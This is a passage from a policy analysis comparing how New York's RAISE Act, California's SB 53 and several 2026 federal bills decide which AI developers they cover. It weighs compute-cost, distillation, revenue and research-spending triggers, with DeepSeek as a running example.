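The distillation clause partly addressed the objection that a developer can leave a teacher model's cost out of its student's. It gave the student a threshold twenty times lower than the main one, but did not add the teacher's cost to the total. The teacher could belong to another company, so the clause could apply to a developer that trained on a rival's outputs. That developer might not have known whether the clause applied, because few companies publish how many operations they used to train their models or what the training cost.

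The act's definition of distillation narrowed the clause further by covering only supervised learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the examples it receives. The teacher model also had to be larger than the student model, and the student had to have "similar or equivalent capabilities".

DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen far below both limits in the main definition, as it would have under SB 1047. The distillation clause would not have covered it either. V3's teacher was an R1-series model. If DeepSeek built that teacher on V3's base, as it did the released R1, the teacher was the same size as V3 and took only slightly more compute to train, so it was neither larger than V3 nor a frontier model.

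If V3 had instead learned from a much larger American model that met the main definition, DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million would have put it just above the $5 million line. The same run would have cost less than $5 million if GPU time had been about 10% cheaper, at under about $1.79 per GPU-hour, and rental prices have moved by more than that within months. At SemiAnalysis's H100 contract prices, a run with V3's GPU-hours would have been below the line if it started in October 2025 and above it if it started in March 2026, even if the two models were identical.

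DeepSeek would have had no duties in either case. A large developer had to have spent $100 million in total, and DeepSeek would have needed 18 models at $5.576 million each to reach that. Some summaries of the act misplace the $5 million distillation test, which was part of the definition of a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm's guide, lists it among the criteria for a large developer.

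The guide also describes the $5 million as money spent to distill. The act referred to the compute cost "for such model", which more naturally means the cost of the student's whole final run. The difference is very large for V3, because DeepSeek put the cost of all its post-training at $10,000. The act set no minimum for how much of a student's training had to involve the teacher, so a court might have had to decide whether using a teacher in such a small part of training made V3 a distilled model.

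Cheaper forms of distillation would almost certainly not have been covered. A company could have fine-tuned an existing model on a frontier model's outputs, as DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama on R1's, and stayed far below $5 million unless a court also counted the cost of training the existing model.

The clause also covered only one round of distillation. Suppose company A spends $300 million training a model that meets the main definition, company B distills it for $20 million, and company C distills B's model for $20 million. B's model is a frontier model, but C's isn't, because the clause required the teacher model to meet the main definition, and B's model qualified only through distillation.

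Exempting students of ordinary models is reasonable. If the legislature doesn't consider a teacher powerful enough to regulate, a smaller model with similar abilities gives it no new reason to act. That reasoning doesn't apply to C, whose teacher the act treated as a frontier model. A developer could also have trained a teacher with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, and distilled it without limit.

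The $5 million floor benefited large developers by exempting distilled models that cost less than that to make. In the March version, every model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model, whatever it cost. A laboratory that trained one model for $150 million and distilled 30 small versions for $1 million each would have needed safety protocols covering 31 frontier models under the March version, but only one under the June text.

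A commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended the floor for a different reason. The commenter feared that without it, the bill would cover a hedge fund that had spent $100 million on specialised models if an intern then distilled a frontier model for a few hundred dollars. But even the March version counted only spending on frontier models, so the spending on specialised models would have counted only if they were frontier models themselves.

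Mowshowitz asked OpenAI's o3-pro model how many companies the clause would affect. The chatbot's guess was that probably no distillations cost more than $5 million at the time, and that by 2029 about six companies might pass that mark, in addition to six that trained the largest models. Even if that guess proved right, the six distillers would have had duties only if they had also spent more than $100 million in total.

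### From compute cost to revenue

In New York, a governor who wants changes to a bill can sign it in return for a promise that the legislature will pass a second bill amending it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains this procedure, known as chapter amendments. On 19 December 2025, Hochul signed the text passed in June, which still included the compute-cost tests. She signed the second bill on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

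The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it was signed, and Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act enters into force* lists it as in force from 19 March. The second bill moved the date to 1 January 2027, but that change took effect only when Hochul signed it. The compute-cost tests therefore appear to have been in force for eight days, too short to matter much in practice.

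In her memorandum on the original bill, Hochul complained that it "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). The changes she listed were standardised safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, allowances for models modified by third parties, and a new state office. She does not mention compute cost or revenue in the passages that Davis Wright Tremaine reproduces. Her complaint also doesn't fit the cost test well, because New York had defined training cost more precisely than California did in SB 1047.

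The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), does not mention the change either. The legislative findings in the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), also do not mention it.

City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, which already used revenue. The sponsors wanted to keep computational cost but lost. According to the article, this mattered because some developers raise billions from investors while earning little or nothing, and because AI companies in countries such as China generally have lower revenue.

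The most likely reason for the change is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) presents that alignment as the answer to her concerns. There is no public evidence that she or the legislature found the definition of compute cost unworkable.

### No cost test in the amended law

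As amended, the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever they cost. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The section no longer includes the terms "compute cost" and "knowledge distillation."

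| | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December | Amended March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing included in the cost | "training a model" | the final training run | no cost test |
| Main test for a frontier model | over 10^26 operations and $100 million | the same | over 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | any model distilled from one that meets the main test | only if it costs over $5 million | no separate test |
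| Size of developer | over $100 million on frontier models, including one that cost over $5 million | over $100 million on frontier models | over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of total compute cost | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

Law firms' summaries disagree mainly because they describe different versions. Davis Wright Tremaine's December guide still gives the $100 million test, alongside the lower fines that Hochul had negotiated for the amended law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) is clearer, explaining in early January that the signed statute used compute cost but that a revenue test would replace it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confusingly lists the $500 million revenue test under the heading "Cost Threshold", although revenue is not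 a training cost and a company's revenue could exceed that threshold without the company spending more on its models.

The amended law also explicitly counts a developer's own operations from both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A model that passes 10^26 operations only because of its reinforcement learning is therefore a frontier model, whereas its status under SB 1047 was uncertain. A distilled model counts as one only if it passes 10^26 operations itself, so V3 would be outside the amended law whichever model was its teacher.

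Anyone who trains a frontier model, whatever their revenue, must publish basic information about it when releasing it and must report critical safety incidents. But the Assembly's companion to the amending bill, on the New York State Senate's website, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties only when a large frontier developer breaks the rules. These duties would therefore be hard to enforce against a company that spends billions on training but has less than $500 million in revenue.

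Large frontier developers must also pay for the new state office in "pro rata shares". The bill doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to, and the office can write rules to implement the law. The office could perhaps base the shares on training expenditure, but that would affect only how much each company pays, not which companies have duties.

New York has since opened registration for large frontier developers, who must register by 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would require independent audits and could limit the computing resources AI companies use.

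## Triggers on research spending or revenue

New York's amended law uses a developer's revenue to determine whether its heaviest duties apply, as California's SB 53 already did. A legislature could also base the trigger on a company's total spending on AI research. With either trigger, regulators don't have to work out what a single model cost, because both figures cover the whole company.

### A billion dollars a year

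*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, makes the fullest case for a spending trigger. Its sample statute would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on "covered artificial intelligence research and development" in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The wording is illustrative, and the paper notes that a legislature could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

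The sample defines covered research as any activity intended to develop or train models with broad abilities that match or exceed ordinary human thinking. This includes staff, data, experiments, failed runs and teacher models. Only the company's total matters, so nobody has to divide research between models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute is becoming both a worse guide to ability and harder to count. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini outperformed many larger models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below SB 1047's thresholds. Legislators who base a law on compute also have to decide how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. If a covered model discovers a design that makes its successor much cheaper to train, the successor could escape the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could answer such questions, but expect the answers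 to be complicated and to differ from state to state.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that no rule about models would address. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from theft, or to screen employees who could sabotage its safety systems. They think AI developers are much more like banks than like drug makers. US law regulates banks largely as institutions, because their products change quickly and a failure in the bank's own processes can suddenly make a safe product risky. Medicines change slowly, so regulators can approve them one at a time.

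The practical argument for a trigger based on research spending is that a company's spending changes more slowly than its models do, so legislators without technical training can keep up with it. A high threshold also spares small companies. OpenAI spent about five times the suggested threshold on research computing alone in 2024, while Z.ai and MiniMax were far below it.

### What a spending trigger gets wrong

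A company can spend a great deal on harmless AI. The sample definition excludes some of it, such as software that classifies images or processes insurance claims, because that software isn't meant to have broad abilities. But it would still cover a company that spent $1.5 billion on a general model that turned out mediocre. That mistake is tolerable if the duties are mostly to disclose information, but much more serious if they include licences or inspections.

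The more serious mistake is to miss a company that builds a highly capable model while spending less than the threshold. DeepSeek's R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 in January 2025, and DeepSeek spent about $170 million on AI infrastructure in all of 2025. Lambert's estimate of $500 million a year to run the company is still only half the suggested $1 billion threshold. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fourfold each year, as Amodei estimated, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million in two years.

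Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they do not have a very good answer for that case. They argue that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most powerful models would pose additional risks.

Companies could also split their research among several legal entities, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect such a split to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for a company that divides itself in two, but less so for a joint venture or a partly owned laboratory.

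A separate draft statute by Ball treats two companies as affiliates if one holds at least 25% of the votes in the other. If the statute added up affiliates' spending, a small laboratory would be covered as soon as a large technology company bought a quarter of its voting shares.

Relabelling is harder to stop than splitting because a company can do it in its own accounts. It could describe an experiment as product maintenance, or record a cluster as capacity for serving customers. This would not bring Anthropic below the threshold, since its R&D expense is far above $1 billion, but it could easily change whether a company near the threshold meets it.

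The sample statute doesn't define "spent" either. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending of about $1.5 billion in the first seven months of 2026 would be above the threshold, but its recorded expenses, about a ninth as large, would be far below it. Ball's draft counts spending that standard US accounting rules recognise and that is "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research. Because of the word "predominantly", a cluster used 55% for research could count in full and one used 45% not at all.

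### SB 53's revenue test

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws). A *large* frontier developer also had more than $500 million in gross revenue, together with its affiliates, in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information when it releases such a model and must report serious safety incidents. Only large ones must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

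A California Assembly committee first added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller startups. According to a later Assembly analysis, raising the threshold to $500 million was one of several changes meant to answer the bill's opponents.

A revenue trigger avoids almost every difficulty of measuring training costs. Companies already record their revenue and auditors often check it, so the state needs no rules on which experiments to count, what rental price to use or how long a chip lasts. SB 53 counts revenue from all sources, so nobody has to decide how much of it came from AI.

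Revenue is an incomplete measure of a developer's resources, however, because it does not include money from investors. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary on the federal bills, calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, a founder of Safe Superintelligence. Investors valued that laboratory at $32 billion when it had released very little. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would be a frontier developer under California law but not a large frontier developer. It would have to report safety incidents, but it would not have to publish information about the model unless it released it.

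The test also takes effect with a delay, so a developer whose revenue for the year passes $500 million in February doesn't become a large frontier developer until the following January.

### DeepSeek under SB 53

The Information put DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 at the equivalent of about $66 million. At that pace, revenue for the full year would be about $113 million, less than a quarter of California's threshold.

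Counting affiliates could change that result. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, would count as an affiliate if the same people control both companies. It would need about $390 million in revenue for the two companies' combined revenue to exceed the threshold.

The question doesn't arise yet because DeepSeek's known models are too small. Pre-training V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations, roughly a tenth of SB 53's threshold of 10^26. But a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $162 million at V3's efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, roughly a ninth of what DeepSeek spent on infrastructure in those seven months. DeepSeek could therefore afford to train a frontier model, and it would still avoid the heavier duties if High-Flyer's revenue didn't count.

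### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has considered several definitions, none of which had become law by September 2026. The first appeared in a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft kept California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and, for large developers, $500 million in annual revenue. It also required a company to have more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists among the draft's departures from state law. A laboratory with no revenue would therefore have had no duties as a frontier developer, however large its models.

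Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan revised these definitions in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. For the two higher tiers, the bill combines revenue with research spending over the previous 36 months:

- a large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in "AI-related development expenditures";
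- a very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such expenditures.

Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying coverage to substantial research investment would keep smaller innovators free of rules meant for a handful of companies. The $1 billion threshold is lower than Ball and Ramakrishnan's, since a company can reach it by spending about $333 million a year.

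The FRONTIER Act closes the Ilya loophole only in part, although *Congress moves at tech pace* credits it with closing the loophole. The large tier requires both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that spent $10 billion and sold nothing would remain in the lowest tier. The following examples assume that each developer has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and has had steady revenue and general AI research spending for three years.

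| Developer's revenue and research spending per year | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | SB 53, large | FRONTIER Act, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue, $2 billion of research | Covered | No | No |
| $100 million of revenue, $500 million of research | No | No | Covered |
| $600 million of revenue, $300 million of research | No | Covered | No |

The FRONTIER Act defines spending better than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample does. The Act counts money paid or owed for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, whether the company expenses it immediately or over several years. A chip bought for research would therefore seem to count in full at purchase, regardless of how long the company expects it to last.

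The definition has no rule for chips that a company uses for both research and customers. It also covers any kind of AI, so a carmaker that had trained one frontier model would have to count its spending on self-driving software. If DeepSeek trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, its revenue would already be high enough for the large tier. It spent about $1.7 billion on infrastructure between January 2025 and July 2026, and would meet the spending threshold if about three fifths of that went to development. Once staff costs were added, a somewhat smaller share would be enough.

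The bill's definition of an affiliate also seems to contain a drafting error. It refers only to control "through an intermediary", so a literal reading would exclude a subsidiary that a company owns directly. SB 53 covers both direct and indirect control. A court would probably try to avoid that reading, but a developer that wanted to split its spending could argue for it.

The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's thresholds but not lower them. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this power as a way to fit the thresholds to the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. Raising the thresholds can remove companies that prove harmless from the Act's coverage, but it can't add a low-spending developer whose models prove dangerous. Such a developer becomes more likely each year as costs fall.

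Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) still uses training cost as a trigger. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at the prevailing US price of cloud computing, and it has no test based on the number of computing operations. The Secretary of Homeland Security would determine the price, whereas SB 1047 would have let developers choose a convenient one. The bill doesn't specify the date of that price, so a model's status could change after training as cloud prices rise or fall.

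The word "developed" may also be broader than SB 1047's "trained" and could include experiments. At the October 2026 transaction price of $2.74 per GPU-hour, V4-Pro's pre-training would cost about $22 million by V3's method. Multiplying that by MiniMax's ratio of research to final runs gives $95 million, just under the limit, while using OpenAI's ratio gives $225 million. DeepSeek would still be exempt, because the bill applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from the technology itself. That condition is much harder to apply than a simple revenue test, because a company that used its model to choose advertisements, for example, would have to work out how much of its advertising revenue came from the model.

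Anthropic proposed a different combination in June 2026, according to Quartz (2026). Its rules would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A laboratory with no sales would still be covered if it spent enough on research and development. V4-Pro's pre-training fell only about 3% short of 10^25 operations, so its post-training probably took it over that threshold. Whether the rules covered DeepSeek would then depend on how much of its infrastructure spending counted as research.

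| Text | Operations | Training cost | Research spending | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | over 10^26 | none | none | over $500 million a year for large developers |
| Great American AI Act, draft | over 10^26 | none | none | over $50 million a year, or $500 million for large developers |
| FRONTIER Act | over 10^26 | none | at least $1 billion (large) or $10 billion (very large) in 36 months | over $50 million (large) or $5 billion (very large) in 36 months |
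| AI Kill Switch Act | none | over $100 million at US cloud prices | none | at least $500 million a year from the technology |
| Anthropic's proposal | over 10^25 | none | over $1 billion, or the revenue test | over $500 million from AI, or the spending test |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. Later that month, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

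### Four tests for a trigger

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The table below compares the triggers on advance notice and outside verification. It also covers how a developer could game each trigger and how well each one tracks capability, which the law doesn't list.

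| Trigger | Known before training? | Can it be audited? | Easiest way to game it | Does it track capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Mostly, though post-training is hard to forecast | Yes, from training records | Move work into a teacher model that doesn't count | Best of the four, but weakening |
| Cost of the final run | Roughly, if the law fixes the price at the start | Yes, if the law defines the price | Choose a low price or call part of the run research | Fairly well, until prices change |
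| Research spending | Yes, from past spending or a budget | Partly, since research and customer service share chips | Relabel research as something else | Loosely, and only for the company as a whole |
| Revenue | Yes, from the previous year | Most easily | Delay sales or give the model away | Hardly at all |

The two company-wide triggers give developers better advance notice of whether they are covered. A developer knows last year's revenue in January, and under the FRONTIER Act it would know on the first day of each month whether it had passed the spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause about planned spending would also cover a new company in its first year, which a test based only on past figures would miss.

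Research spending is harder to audit than supporters of a spending trigger suggest. An auditor can confirm that a company paid for 10,000 chips, but must rely on the company's own usage records to find out what the chips did. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. That was fair when a model's final run was mostly pre-training, but the long list of exceptions in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that compute is much less straightforward now.

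Developers could game any of the four, but some are more expensive to game than others. To stay below a revenue threshold, a company has to give up or postpone income, which few would do for long. Relabelling research as something else costs almost nothing, although a company that had claimed the same work as research on its tax return would find the new label hard to defend.

The main reason to keep counting training operations is that they help predict a model's capability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that capability rose fairly predictably with the scale of pre-training for several years, so a regulator could estimate from a developer's resources what its next model would be able to do. That relationship is now weakening, but revenue never had such a relationship with capability. SB 53 uses revenue for a separate purpose, to pick out "well-resourced"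 companies among those that have already passed the compute threshold. Research spending would do that better because it includes spending funded by investors.

The Center for Data Innovation wants a definition based on the abilities that make a model dangerous, rather than on fixed figures. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, develop that definition. Such a definition would cover a cheap but capable model, which every trigger in the table can miss, but it could not determine a developer's duties before training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brought new legal duties.
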